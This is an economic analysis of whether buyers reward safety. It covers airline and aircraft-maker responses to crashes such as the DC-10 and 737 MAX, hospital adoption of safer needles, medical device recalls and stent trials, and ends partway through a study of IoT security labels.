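Mainstream airlines of the same type in the same region usually have safety records that statisticians cannot tell apart, and they hardly mention safety in their advertising. In theory, though, they have a good reason to compete on it. In Savage's model, two equally safe airlines on a route undercut each other until neither makes a profit. If one is much safer, it can charge more to nervous passengers while the other sells cheaper tickets to everyone else. Both then profit, and their margins grow as the gap in safety widens.

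Savage offers several explanations for why airlines don't openly advertise their safety. Airlines consider it unseemly to boast of having fewer crashes than a competitor. Boasting could also backfire by reminding people that planes crash, and General Motors executives reportedly had the same fear about Ford's 1956 campaign. So airlines hint at safety instead, by mentioning their experienced mechanics or by offering good service in the hope that passengers will infer good safety. That inference may be wrong, since two researchers found that complaints about service went with worse safety among 21 regional US airlines, but not among the nine major ones. Passengers can also compare timetables and legroom much more easily than maintenance, so airlines have easier ways to stand out.

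The model also works only if passengers differ enough in how much they value safety. The most cautious passenger has to value it roughly twice as much as the least cautious, or the less safe airline can't make a profit. Savage knew of no study that had measured this variation. People seem to share a strong dislike of the risk, though. In the 1970s, psychologists asked people about 30 common hazards, and commercial aviation scored highest for dread, well above handguns and motorcycles. If nearly everybody wants very safe flights, similar safety records could be a sign that the market is working.

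The risk is also so small that rational passengers would not pay much to reduce it. On US domestic jets between 1979 and 1986, a passenger's chance of dying was about 1 in 7.4 million per flight. At $10 million per life, removing that risk would have been worth about $1.35 a flight. If a crash convinced passengers that one airline was twice as dangerous as the others, a fare cut of about $1.35 would compensate them. Many people would pay more than that to leave an hour later. Dread of crashes makes the true figure higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change most bookings.

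The weak reaction to crashes is hard to interpret. Rose points out that even a good airline will occasionally have an accident, so passengers may learn little from a crash. Those who keep flying with the airline might be ignoring its safety record, or they might be judging it correctly. Passengers might even abandon a careless airline so quickly that no large airline dares to become one. Studies of ordinary crashes can't distinguish these possibilities.

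### The DC-10

Aircraft makers have more reason than airlines to fear a crash, because one design flaw can affect hundreds of planes. The best-known early case is the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. On 25 May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. McDonnell Douglas lost about 10% of its stock market value, roughly $100 million, in four days, and another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, withdrew the model's certificate and grounded it.

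Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, looked for the same effect in 76 other crashes between 1966 and 1981. In the 19 that raised doubts about the aircraft itself, the maker lost an average of 3.8% of its value, or $21.3 million. He then tried to separate the costs of regulatory action and legal compensation from the remaining loss caused by the market, such as airlines buying fewer planes. He concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not explain the whole loss and that market forces therefore help to make flying safe.

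The method's weak point is that the market's share is whatever the other two parts don't explain. If the researcher underestimates how much investors expected FAA-ordered repairs to cost, the difference looks like a loss of customers. Rose doubted the conclusion for this reason. The FAA can force a maker to redesign its aircraft before selling any more, and in 1979 investors had good reason to worry about that even before the grounding.

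The average also depends heavily on one crash. If the dollar figures are comparable, the four-day loss after the Chicago crash is about a quarter of the total for all 19 crashes. Chalk's data showed no significant loss for Boeing or Lockheed, and even the DC-10 result is uncertain. An earlier paper had put McDonnell Douglas's net loss at 14% to 22%, depending on the date in July 1979. When another economist tried to reproduce that result, the estimates ranged from a 21% loss to a 1% gain, and none were statistically significant. The share price had partly recovered as investigators came to suspect poor maintenance by the airline.

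After a second DC-10 crash, at Sioux City in July 1989, early reports blamed the design of the hydraulic system, but this time the FAA did not ground the fleet. McDonnell Douglas shares fell 0.9% the next day, when the market fell 0.7%, and rose over the following week. Two crashes are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern is what one would expect if investors worried more about regulatory action than about losing customers.

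Some passengers avoided the DC-10 for a few weeks after one crashed at Sioux City in 1989. The statistician Arnold Barnett and his colleagues studied 14 routes and found that one in three people who would normally have chosen a DC-10 avoided it in the first two weeks. After eight weeks, bookings were within 10% of their old level. Barnett had earlier studied 18 routes after the 1979 DC-10 crash in Chicago. He found no change in the plane's share of passengers between the six months before the crash and a period starting about six months after it.

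### What passengers said and did about the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was a harder test of passengers' loyalty because the evidence of a defect was unusually clear and well publicised. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases an automatic system that relied on a single sensor had pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts. Regulators then grounded the model worldwide for 20 months.

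In each of two American surveys reported by Travel Weekly in spring 2019, 70% of respondents said they would hesitate to fly on the Boeing 737 MAX. The consultancy Atmosphere Research Group surveyed 2,000 travellers, and 40% said they would pay more for a flight on another plane. The bank UBS surveyed 1,000 people, and two-thirds said they seldom or never checked the type of aircraft before booking. Many people who intended to avoid the MAX might therefore not have noticed they were on one.

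These are stated preferences, and Barnett expected them to mean little. In INFORMS's *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (2020), he recalled a 2017 incident in which security staff dragged a bloodied passenger off a United Airlines plane. Among people who knew of the incident, 79% said they would choose American over United if all else were equal, and 44% said they would pay 30% more and change planes to avoid United. Yet United's traffic and profits rose. But Barnett also noted that Southwest estimated it lost $100 million in revenue after an engine on one of its planes exploded in 2018 and killed a passenger. He thought the MAX would be different because experts around the world would have examined it before it flew again, and he bet that it would fly full.

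*A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes* (Zhang, 2020), an MIT master's thesis supervised by Barnett, examined whether passengers avoided booking flights on the MAX. American Airlines planned to bring the aircraft back on 18 August 2020 and use it for five of its 12 daily flights from Miami to New York. On 1 March, Zhang used the airline's online seat maps to count the occupied seats at those five departure times in the two weeks before and after the planned switch. The flights on the old aircraft had 29.6 occupied seats on average and the MAX flights had 29.0. Random shuffling of the flights produced differences this large about half the time. On an Air Canada route from Calgary to Toronto, the average rose from 5.4 seats to 8.7 after the planned switch. Fares and the flights' share of daily bookings did not suggest avoidance either.

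This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Zhang studied only two routes and counted people who had booked and chosen seats five months ahead, which most passengers don't do. By the time of the Air Canada count, in April, the pandemic had emptied many of the flights. The MAX was still grounded and did not return that August. People who booked early may have assumed they could change later, or may never have looked at the aircraft type. The thesis shows that the fears people reported to pollsters did not show up in these early bookings, but it can't show what passengers did once the plane was back.

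Reports from the MAX's first weeks back in service also suggest that surveys overstated how many passengers would avoid it. Calder (2021), in *Boeing 737 Max fears have not affected bookings*, found that the Brazilian airline Gol filled 81% of its seats in December 2020, one point less than a year earlier, though it was running about a third fewer flights and most of its 737s were older versions. American's first MAX flights were full, but Skift (2021) pointed out that they carried officials and aviation enthusiasts, and that the New Year holiday followed. People who flew during the pandemic were probably also less cautious than average. Even so, the head of Atmosphere, whose survey produced one of the 70% figures, told Skift that far fewer people would avoid the plane than had said they would.

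People still look for ways to avoid a suspect plane when it is in the news. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the travel site Kayak recorded 15 times as many searches that excluded the MAX 9, according to AVweb's *Booking Tool Allows Passengers To Opt Out Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*. That may still be a small number, and it counts searches rather than bookings. If the reaction was brief, it would match what happened after the Sioux City crash, which remains the best direct evidence on how passengers treat a suspect plane.

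### Airlines as buyers of aircraft

Boeing's customers are airlines, which know far more about aircraft than passengers do. Airlines had ordered 4,387 of the new 737s by the end of 2017. *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing* (Divakaruni and Navarro, 2025) cites a 2020 estimate that the crashes and grounding cost Boeing $21 billion in fines, compensation and legal fees, and up to $60 billion more from 1,200 cancelled orders. If the estimate for cancelled orders is correct, it would be a very large market penalty.

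This figure may overstate what Boeing lost because of safety concerns. It works out at $50 million per cancelled plane, which looks like the price of the aircraft rather than the profit on it. Airlines also had little use for new planes in 2020, when the pandemic stopped most air travel, so some of those cancellations would have happened anyway. The grounding delayed every MAX order too, which may have led even customers who thought the plane was safe to cancel. No one has worked out how many airlines left Boeing because they no longer trusted it.

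The grounding also shifted some of the cost to passengers. Southwest flew two-thirds of all MAX flights in the United States, and its only other aircraft were older 737s. Divakaruni and Navarro found that, with fewer planes available, Southwest's fares rose by an average of 1.7% on the routes where it had used the MAX, about five times as much as its operating costs rose. An airline in that position has reason to want its aircraft back in service quickly and has little chance of replacing them with a different model.

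Boeing and Airbus have about 90% of the market for commercial aircraft between them. After a panel known as a door plug came off a Boeing plane flown by Alaska Airlines in January 2024, the FAA grounded 177 aircraft, and Boeing lost over $9 billion of its market value by early afternoon on the next trading day. *Boeing's market cap takes a $9 billion hit* (Daniel, 2024) reported that Bank of America analysts nevertheless expected no material effect on Boeing that year. Aircraft were in short supply and Airbus was already building as many as it could, so an airline that wanted to leave Boeing often couldn't have switched to Airbus.

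Later orders support the analysts. Boeing took 1,000 orders in 2025 through the end of November, 461 of them for 737s, according to Forecast International's *Airbus and Boeing Report November 2025 Commercial Aircraft Orders and Deliveries* (2025). After cancellations and conversions, it had 908 net orders and a backlog of 6,019 planes, according to ARY News' *Boeing deliveries fall 17% in November, trail Airbus*. Airbus had just cut its delivery target for the year by 4%, to 790, because of a quality problem. Boeing (2026) reported 314 deliveries in the first half of 2026, including 243 737s. Boeing's monthly list (2026) shows 121 more orders in June, 108 of them for the MAX.

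At that rate of delivery, the backlog would keep Boeing's factories busy for nearly ten years, so losing new orders would take years to reduce its deliveries. Suppose an airline decides today to buy from Airbus the planes that Boeing would have delivered in ten years. If Boeing's managers discount future profits at 8% a year, a dollar lost then matters to them as much as 46 cents lost now. Many of them will also have retired by then. In the meantime, Boeing's income depends on how many planes it can build and deliver, so regulators have more immediate power over it than customers do.

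An aircraft maker with one competitor still has more reason to avoid safety failures than a monopolist would, because airlines can move some of their orders. A maker that lost its customers' trust for long enough would eventually lose business. The Bank of America analysts themselves warned that repeated problems could damage sales of the MAX, and Boeing would lose some of its protection if the aircraft shortage ended.

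### Eight incidents in 2024

Investors did seem to think that Airbus would benefit. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) is an event study of eight events in the first half of 2024, starting with the door plug, in which nobody died. The averages across the eight events were as follows.

| Company | Abnormal return, three days | Abnormal return, seven days |
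|---|---|---|
| Boeing | −3.69% | −6.30% |
| Airbus | +2.11% | +3.86% |
| Embraer (a smaller Brazilian maker) | +2.50% | +3.64% |

These gains are among the clearest signs in aviation that investors rewarded firms whose own products had not failed. If investors had feared tighter rules or less flying across the industry, the shares of all three firms should have fallen.

Three of the eight events overlap. They took place on 7, 8 and 11 March, consecutive trading days, so any loss Boeing suffered on 8 March counts three times in the three-day average. If only one of the three is kept, Boeing's average loss is between 2.8% and 3.8%, depending on which one. The overlap therefore has little effect on the size of the result, but the eight events provide less evidence than eight separate incidents would. Cró and colleagues used statistical tests designed for this problem, and the result remained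 significant. However, two of the dates fell on a weekend, and some incidents, such as an emergency landing by a United Airlines 777, may have had little to do with how Boeing builds planes.

It is also unclear what investors expected Airbus to gain. With its factories full, Airbus could not have sold many more planes soon, but it could have charged more per plane or filled its order book further ahead. Investors may also have expected the FAA to slow Boeing's production, which would help Airbus even if no airline cared about safety. That expectation was reasonable, because an FAA audit after the door-plug failure found faults in 33 of 89 checks of MAX production.

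Shares in 55 airlines showed no significant reaction on average. But shares in the airlines with the most Boeing aircraft in their fleets fell by 1.47% over three days, while shares in those with the fewest rose by 1.15%. Shares in airlines with poor safety records fell by 1.91%. Cró and colleagues describe this as guilt by association, in which passengers think worse of an airline because of the planes it flies. Late deliveries would also produce a split between Boeing's customers and other airlines. Ryanair, which flies mostly Boeing aircraft, had to cut its planned flights because its new planes were late.

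### Parts suppliers

Further up the supply chain, a company's ability to sell at all depends on certification. Boeing answers to the FAA for the parts its suppliers make, and a company that wants to sell replacement parts directly to US airlines generally needs FAA approval for both the design and its production system. Large manufacturers also expect suppliers to be certified under AS9100, an aerospace version of the ISO 9001 quality standard. An independent auditor checks how the supplier controls its work, for example whether it can trace each part and record each repair. As with the Top Safety Pick award, a supplier gets no extra credit for going well beyond the standard.

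A manufacturer can also inspect what it receives and record defects, so it could pay careful suppliers more or give them more work. No published study appears to have measured whether suppliers with better safety records are paid more, and there is little evidence on suppliers in general. The closest evidence concerns losses after accidents. In research that Cró and colleagues summarise, engine makers lost an average of 1.64% of their market value on the first day after an airline accident, and their income fell in the following months. The researchers suggest that blame falls on everyone involved until investigators find the cause. If so, careful engine makers suffer along with careless ones.

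A supplier can suffer financially when a buyer objects to its quality, as happened after the door-plug failure. Spirit AeroSystems, which had been part of Boeing until 2005, built the 737's fuselage and fitted the plug. US investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that Spirit's staff could repair damaged rivets, and that the plane left without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. In March 2024 Boeing stopped accepting fuselages that still needed repairs, so Spirit could deliver fewer of them and ran short of cash.

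This was a commercial penalty for poor quality, imposed by a buyer that could see the defects. But Boeing had no other source of 737 fuselages and could not let Spirit fail. Boeing advanced Spirit $425 million that spring and agreed in July to buy it for $4.7 billion in shares, about 30% above its market price before news of the talks. The purchase closed in December 2025, and Airbus took over the plants that made parts for Airbus aircraft. Boeing gained control over the quality of its fuselages by owning the factory, and Spirit's shareholders received a premium that was not a reward for safety.

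## Do hospitals pay for safer medical devices?

Hospitals, like airlines, buy equipment that they understand much better than their customers do. But the person who chooses a medical device often neither pays for it nor risks being hurt by it. With a pacemaker, the doctor usually picks the brand, the hospital pays and the patient bears the risk. With a syringe, the purchasing department usually decides, and the person at risk may be a nurse. Many hospitals also buy through group purchasing organisations, which negotiate with manufacturers for their members. One, Premier, supplied more than 1,500 health care facilities (Swain, 2005, *Safety-Needle Manufacturers Finally Reaping Rewards*).

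These negotiations make it hard to detect a price premium for safety. Goel (2022), in *Essays in Industrial Organization and Health Economics*, quotes a Boston hospital's supply chain director complaining that manufacturers charged one hospital $1,800 for a pacemaker and another $5,000 for the same model. When identical devices can differ this much in price, a higher price for a safer one may only reflect the hospital's weak bargaining. The best evidence on hospitals comes from what they bought, and safer needles are the clearest case.

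### Safer needles before the law

A nurse who pricks herself with a used needle may catch hepatitis B, hepatitis C or HIV. GAO's *Occupational Safety* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit office, estimated that hollow needles caused about 236,000 such injuries a year in American hospitals. Few led to infection, and even when the patient had HIV, the average chance of catching it was 0.3%. But injured workers might need weeks of unpleasant drugs, and had to wait some time to learn whether they were infected.

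Manufacturers had known for years how to make needles safer, for example by adding a shield that slides over the needle or a spring that pulls it back. *Impact of Needlestick Safety & Prevention Act (HR5178) on Hospital Worker Injury* (Phillips, 2012) reports that they obtained more than 2,000 US patents for safer sharp devices in the decade after 1988. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tested some of these devices in six hospitals between 1993 and 1995. Staff drew blood with ordinary needles for about a year and then switched to safer ones. They reported 86 injuries with the ordinary needles and 41 with the safer ones.

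Hospitals still bought few safer needles. Relias Media's *Safer needles work, but not penetrating market* reports 1997 estimates by Janine Jagger, who ran a research centre on needle injuries at the University of Virginia. Safer designs had up to half the market for intravenous lines, but less than 15% each for blood-drawing needles, syringes and catheters.

A survey two years later found a similar pattern. For *Prevalence of Safer Needle Devices and Factors Associated with Their Adoption* (2002), Sinclair, Maxfield and colleagues telephoned a random sample of 494 US hospitals between November 1999 and February 2000. About 83% had adopted at least one kind of safer device, and 52% used needleless intravenous systems in every unit where they were appropriate. But about a third had no safer blood-drawing devices in any unit where they were appropriate, and more than half had no safer syringes.

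### Was the safer needle worth its price?

GAO estimated that safer needles would prevent about 69,000 injuries a year in hospitals. Whether hospitals would save money depended on the price of the needles and the cost of treating each injury. GAO tried three values of each and estimated the following net savings for all US hospitals together.

| Price of a safer needle, compared with an ordinary one | Treatment costs $500 per injury | Treatment costs $1,500 | Treatment costs $2,500 |
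|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | −$47 million | +$21 million | +$90 million |
| 2 times | −$129 million | −$60 million | +$9 million |
| 3.5 times | −$374 million | −$306 million | −$237 million |

Hospitals come out ahead in three of the nine cases. The table is based on the assumption that safer needles would add $81 million to $408 million a year to hospitals' costs, although GAO's own summary gives $70 million to $352 million. By the table's figures, preventing one injury costs about $1,200 if safer needles are 1.5 times as expensive, $2,400 if they are twice as expensive, and $5,900 at the highest price. A hospital considering only its immediate bills could reasonably have refused to pay the two higher amounts.

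The calculation leaves out lost working time, workers' distress, compensation claims and later treatment for those who became infected. GAO expected safer needles to prevent at least 25 hepatitis B and 16 hepatitis C infections a year, and said it could not estimate how many HIV infections they would prevent. In the middle case, where hospitals lose $60 million, the loss is about $1.5 million per hepatitis infection prevented. Counting HIV infections and the fear that follows every injury would strengthen the case for safer needles, but it's not obvious that they were worth buying at every price.

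The benefit is also less certain than the CDC trial suggests. *Circumstances of Percutaneous Sharps Injuries in German Healthcare Workers* reports that later assessments rated the evidence from low-quality and inconsistent to moderate, with better support for devices used to draw blood or inject into veins.

### Why hospitals were slow to buy

A safety director at a health workers' union told Relias Media in 1997 that hospitals would not pay the extra 20 cents or so per device until someone forced them to. The survey partly supports this view. Nearly half of the hospitals expected difficulty with the cost, and that expectation was the best predictor of which had not adopted safer devices. Hospitals were also slow to adopt safer syringes, which had one of the largest proportional price differences from ordinary versions. The manufacturer Becton Dickinson (BD) put the price of a typical ordinary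 syringe at 9 cents and a safer one at 30.

But expected cost explained only 8% of the variation in adoption between hospitals. Its true influence was probably larger, because a single survey answer is a crude measure of cost, but other causes could still explain much of the variation. A hospital's size and its state's legislative activity also helped to predict adoption in the survey. Jagger blamed cost less than she blamed hospitals' slow process for approving any new device and the fact that few workers complained. An official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, added that purchasing managers had not realized how much they could save by preventing injuries.

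Some of the new devices were awkward to use. In the CDC trial, 44% of workers preferred the safer needles and 33% preferred the ordinary ones. Of the 41 injuries with safer needles, 33 happened before the worker activated the safety feature or because the worker never did. Poor design may have put off some buyers, but 95% of the hospitals surveyed said safer needles would not reduce the quality of patient care. The FDA may also have slowed supply by asking for more evidence on safer needles than it had required for the ordinary ones already on sale.

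Purchasing contracts are another possible cause. *Spillovers Across Product Categories in the Medical Device Industry* (Grennan, Gupta and Lederman, 2020) found that a hospital that has a contract with a manufacturer for one type of device is more likely to sign with the same manufacturer for another type. These links accounted for 7% to 18% of the probability of a contract. They favour companies with a wide range of products over a specialist with one safer device.

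Retractable Technologies, a small Texas company whose syringe pulls the needle back after use, took a complaint of this kind to court. It accused two large manufacturers, including BD, and two group purchasing organisations of shutting it out of hospitals, and BD paid $100 million in 2004 to settle. In a second case against BD, a jury in 2013 rejected the claims about exclusive contracts but found that BD had tried to monopolise the safety-syringe market by deception. An appeals court overturned that finding in 2016. Neither the settlement nor the jury's verdict shows whether contracts kept safer needles out of hospitals. A company may settle a weak case to avoid the risk of a trial, and a legal contract can still make it harder for a small company to sell a better product.

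The injured workers also had little say in what the hospital bought. Hospitals paid for their initial treatment and some of their compensation, but the workers bore most of the fear and illness, so much of the harm was an externality. Workers could have pressed the hospital to account for it by demanding higher pay or leaving for a safer employer, but Jagger's remark about the lack of complaints suggests that this pressure was weak. None of the studies measured how much each cause contributed.

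### What the law changed

California passed the first state law on safer needles in September 1998, and at least 16 other states had followed by November 2000. Some of these laws made health departments require safer needles, while others only commissioned studies. President Clinton signed the federal Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act on 6 November 2000. It required employers to consider and use safer devices, document that they had done so, involve frontline staff in choosing them and keep a log of injuries, but it did not ban ordinary needles outright. The federal workplace-safety regulator had required much of this since 1991, but it stepped up its citations and fines after the Act.

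Sales shifted quickly to safer devices. According to Swain, safer models made up 25% of BD's intravenous catheters and 5% to 10% of its injection syringes before 2000. By early 2005, they made up 90% to 95% of the catheters and 60% to 65% of the syringes. Across the US market, 46% of the core hypodermic needles that hospitals bought in 2002 had safety features, and 95% did by 2010, according to Relias Media's *Needlesticks, sharps injuries dropping but safety device push must continue*.

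BD's annual revenue from safety products rose from less than $100 million before 2000 to almost $700 million in 2004. The company had spent about $300 million on its factories, starting a few years before the Act passed. Much of the new revenue must have replaced sales of BD's cheaper needles, so the net gain was smaller. BD, which invested early, still did well, mainly because the law required its customers to buy safety products. Swain reports that many companies began to change their products once they could see that Congress would act.

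The president of BD's medical division said that hospitals in the 1990s had always compared the price of a safer device with that of an ordinary one. After the Act, they compared safer devices with each other, and considered first how well each one worked. This gave makers a reason to improve on the legal minimum. Good Samaritan Hospital in West Islip, New York, for example, found that workers needed two hands to activate the safety feature on its blood-drawing needles, and often didn't activate it. It switched to a retractable needle that cost about a third more, and reported 88% fewer injuries. This is only one hospital, and some of the fall might have happened anyway, because hospitals tend to investigate when their injury rates are unusually high. But the hospital did pay more for safety once the cheapest option was no longer acceptable.

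Injuries also fell. Phillips studied 23,908 injuries reported by 85 hospitals in ten states between 1995 and 2005. The injury rate had not been declining before the Act. In 2001 it dropped by 38% to 42%, depending on whether Phillips counted injuries per staff member, bed or admission, and it stayed well below its earlier level. Phillips could not prove that the Act caused the drop but found it hard to imagine what else that year could have caused it.

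The Act is the most likely cause, but safer needles can't explain the whole drop. GAO had estimated that they would prevent only 29% of injuries from hollow needles, even if every hospital used them. In 2002, fewer than half of core hypodermics had safety features. Massachusetts requires hospitals to report injuries, and its rate fell by only 13% between 2002 and 2008, while the rest of the national market was switching to safer needles. Better training and needle disposal, which the Act also encouraged, probably account for some of the drop in 2001. Hospitals also joined and left Phillips's voluntary reporting network during the study, which may have distorted the figures.

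### What a recall does to a maker's shares and sales

Doctors choose implants themselves and care directly about the patient, so we might expect them to punish a maker whose product fails. When a device has a safety problem, the maker usually recalls it voluntarily under the FDA's supervision. The FDA assigns each recall to one of three classes. Class I, the most serious, is for defects with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. US makers announced 1,059 recalls in 2024, according to Sedgwick's *Recall Index Report Global Medical Device Edition* (2025).

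Investors do not seem to treat most recalls as expensive. Thirumalai and Sinha (2011), in *Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry*, examined recalls from 2002 to 2005 and, contrary to their expectation, found no significant share-price penalty on average. They concluded that the cost of poor quality was not severe. Losses varied with a firm's sales, product range, growth prospects and debt.

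Some companies lose much more than the average when a device proves faulty. When Medtronic stopped selling a faulty defibrillator lead in 2007, its shares fell 12% in a day, and its share of that market dropped from 51% to 47% within a year, according to CBS News' *The Price Medtronic Paid*. A defibrillator is an implant that shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm, and the lead is the wire that connects it to the heart. The New York Times' *Citing Flaws Maker Recalls Heart Devices* (2005) reported that Guidant's shares fell by only 84 cents, to $72.46, when it announced a defibrillator recall. Johnson & Johnson had agreed to buy Guidant for $25.4 billion, which probably supported the price. As with aircraft makers, share prices are only an indirect sign of what customers did.

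Goel measured the customers' reaction directly. In October 2016 St. Jude Medical recalled about 250,000 defibrillators in the United States because their batteries could run out within a day of the first warning, instead of the usual three months. Two patients had died. St. Jude's pacemakers did not have the defect, so any fall in their sales would suggest that buyers had lost trust in the company. Goel compared purchases by 418 hospitals in the year before the recall with those in the year after it, using an equation of this form:

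log(1 + pacemakers bought) = β × (St. Jude, after the recall) + hospital and maker effects + error.

After the recall, hospitals bought about 11% fewer St. Jude pacemakers relative to rival brands (β = −0.11; 95% confidence interval, about 2% to 18% fewer). St. Jude's prices did not change on average. Its pacemaker sales had recovered by the second quarter after the recall, while its rivals' sales stayed somewhat higher than before. Hospitals that had bought most of their pacemakers from St. Jude reacted least. Doctors get used to the brand they trained on, and some are close to its sales staff or do paid consulting for the company.

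These results suggest that expert buyers do punish a maker for a recall, and that the punishment can extend to its products with no defect. But the evidence comes from one recall, and Abbott's takeover of St. Jude in January 2017 may also have affected sales. Goel also left out Boston Scientific, a major rival, because hospitals under-reported their purchases from it.

Doctors may also react to problems that have little to do with safety. In March 2010 Boston Scientific withdrew its defibrillators after finding that it had changed its manufacturing process twice without FDA approval. DAIC (2010), a cardiology trade magazine, reported a survey in which 52% of heart-rhythm specialists said they would be less likely to use the company's devices. Boston Scientific insisted that patients were not at risk (*Study: St. Jude, Medtronic could benefit from Boston Sci woes*, Fierce Biotech). The doctors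 may not have believed this, or may have taken the missing approval as a sign of careless manufacturing. The survey recorded only what doctors said they would do, and the comparison with the 737 MAX is a reason for some caution about how many actually switched.

Some makers have been slow to disclose defects. For three years, Guidant did not tell doctors that one of its defibrillators could short-circuit when a patient needed it, according to The New York Times' *Pacemakers by Guidant Have Flaw* (2005). It kept selling the old units after it began making a corrected version. The FDA later suggested that St. Jude, too, had known about its battery problem for years.

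Managers also have some discretion over whether to recall a product at all. *The decision to recall* describes an experiment with 167 managers at a large device company, who were less likely to recall a product if a doctor could spot the defect before using it. A maker with few recalls may therefore have safe products or a high threshold for issuing recalls, and a hospital can't easily tell which.

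Hospitals also do not always act on a recall. MedCity News (2026) describes a case in which recalled implants stayed in hospital stock and surgeons put them into patients months later.

### Recalls and new products

A recall can also cost a maker time. Ball, Macher and Stern (2019), in *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, used FDA records from 2003 to 2015 to see how recalls affected the gap between a firm's new products. They separated major innovations, which normally need clinical trials, from incremental ones, which the FDA clears because they are similar to devices already on sale. In simplified form, their equation is

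log(days until next new product) = β × log(firm's recent recalls) + γ × log(rivals' recent recalls) + other factors.

A firm's own recalls delayed its next incremental product, while its rivals' recalls brought that product forward. The results for major innovations were weaker because there were few such innovations.

Ball and colleagues estimated that a single recall delays the next incremental product of the same type by about 197 days, which is probably too high. Their method, set out in full in an earlier draft, scales up the effect of a 1% increase in recalls linearly. But the equation uses logarithms, so each extra recall should add less delay than the one before. In the earlier draft, the coefficient (β) for recalls of the same type of product was 0.30 and the average gap was 298 days. Doubling the number of recalls would therefore multiply the gap by 2^0.30, or 1.23, adding about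 69 days.

The delay still hurts the firm, but buyers may have little to do with it. In the earlier draft, recalls for trivial problems delayed a firm's next product about as much as recalls for dangerous ones. If customers' distrust caused the delay, the dangerous problems should have led to longer delays. A simpler explanation is that engineers had to stop work on new products to fix the recalled one. An industry executive told the researchers about a pacemaker recall that had tied up engineers for months.

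Rivals, however, sped up only after more serious recalls, as one would expect if they saw a chance to win customers. After Guidant's recalls in 2005, Medtronic and St. Jude submitted new defibrillators in quick succession, while Guidant's next one took six years. Boston Scientific bought Guidant in 2006, so the recalls may not be the only reason for the gap. The rivals' new products were not necessarily safer than the ones they replaced.

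### What buyers gain from testing before sale

Unlike recalls, which reveal problems with devices already in use, clinical trials can give buyers favorable evidence before they buy. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) uses monthly hospital data from the United States and the European Union for 2004 to 2013 to estimate the value of that information for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery.

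Europe and the United States both required evidence that a stent was safe, but only the United States also required proof that it was effective, which usually meant a large trial. European doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from, compared with 11 for American doctors, and stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But just 20% of the stents sold only in Europe had a published trial, compared with 85% of FDA-approved stents. These trials averaged 280 patients for the Europe-only stents and 1,313 for the FDA-approved ones.

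Many stents were on sale in Europe while their makers were still testing them for the FDA. Grennan and Town compared these with stents that were not in American trials. As the trials went on, European doctors used the tested stents more, and with less variation from month to month. The other stents showed neither change. Makers had chosen better stents for the trials, but doctors seemed equally unsure about both groups at the start, so the trial results probably caused the later difference. If so, expert buyers rewarded makers for evidence.

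The reward was apparently too small to get most makers to run large trials for Europe alone. The American trials took about nine months longer, which would cost about $14 million at an industry estimate of $1.6 million a month. Some makers may also have expected poor results or lacked the money. Grennan and Town calculated that requiring trials at least 16 months longer in Europe would have raised the combined benefit to patients and makers there by 3% to 7%. They could not distinguish the American rules from the best possible policy. Europe also benefited from the American rules. Grennan and Town estimated that Europe's gains from stents would have been 6.4% smaller if the FDA had required no more testing than Europe did.

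The study is about proof that a device works, which is close to safety but not the same. Both regions tested for safety, so the study can't show what doctors would have paid for safety testing. Trials also miss problems that appear only after years of use. Of 193 high-risk devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023, 68 had been subject to a serious recall by July 2025, according to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation*, a report by the regulatory professionals' society RAPS. Many other devices reach patients without a trial. About 98% of orthopaedic devices enter the US market without clinical data, according to the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons.

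Grennan and Town found almost no sign that doctors in Europe learned which stents were best by using them. Nobody there systematically recorded which stent each patient had received and how the patient fared. They estimated that if such records were as informative as trials and cost nothing to collect, the total gain could reach 15% to 18%. Without the records, a European maker whose stent did unusually well in patients could do little to prove it except pay for a trial.

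## Do buyers pay for more secure software and devices?

It is harder to prove that software or a connected device is secure than to show in a trial that a stent works, because attackers keep looking for new ways in. A car that does well in a crash test will do about as well five years later, but a home camera that was secure when it was sold may no longer be, because attackers have since found flaws in its software and the maker has stopped sending updates. Buyers are therefore paying partly for a promise about what the maker will do after the sale.

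### Why security is hard to judge

Security is close to a pure credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, cite a review of the online material for 270 smart devices, which found little about security that a customer could use. (IoT, the internet of things, means everyday objects that connect to the internet.) Owners don't learn much from using the device either. A year without trouble may mean that the device is well defended, that nobody attacked it, or that the owner didn't notice an attack. And if a criminal uses a stolen password, the victim can rarely tell which product leaked it.

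Some of the harm from insecure devices also falls on strangers. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over home cameras and routers that still had their factory passwords, and its operators used them to flood online services with traffic. The cameras mostly kept working, so their owners had little reason to prevent the attacks.

Buyers' interests conflict less with strangers' safety here than they do with heavy cars. A unique password or a prompt update protects the owner and also stops attackers from taking over the device, so strangers benefit too if buyers pay for these features for their own sake. Buyers' self-interest is insufficient only when a feature protects strangers alone, or when the owner has so little to lose that even a cheap feature isn't worth the money.

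### What people would pay for a label

If the problem is that buyers can't see how secure a device is, a label might solve it. Johnson and colleagues tested seven labels on 3,000 British adults. Each person made ten choices for each of two devices, drawn from a set of four: a camera, a television, a thermostat and a wearable such as a fitness tracker. Each choice offered three versions of the device, which differed in features, price and whether they had a label, and the option to buy none. The table shows how a label changed the odds of a participant choosing a device, averaged over the four devices.

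| Label | Odds of choosing the device, compared with no label |
|---|---|
| Grade A (best of seven grades) | 3.6 times |
| Grade D | 2.2 times |
| Grade G (worst) | 0.8 times |
| Seal of approval | 3.1 times |
| Information label, good practices | 5.2 times |
| The same, with a security icon | 5.5 times |
| Information label, weak practices | 2.1 times |

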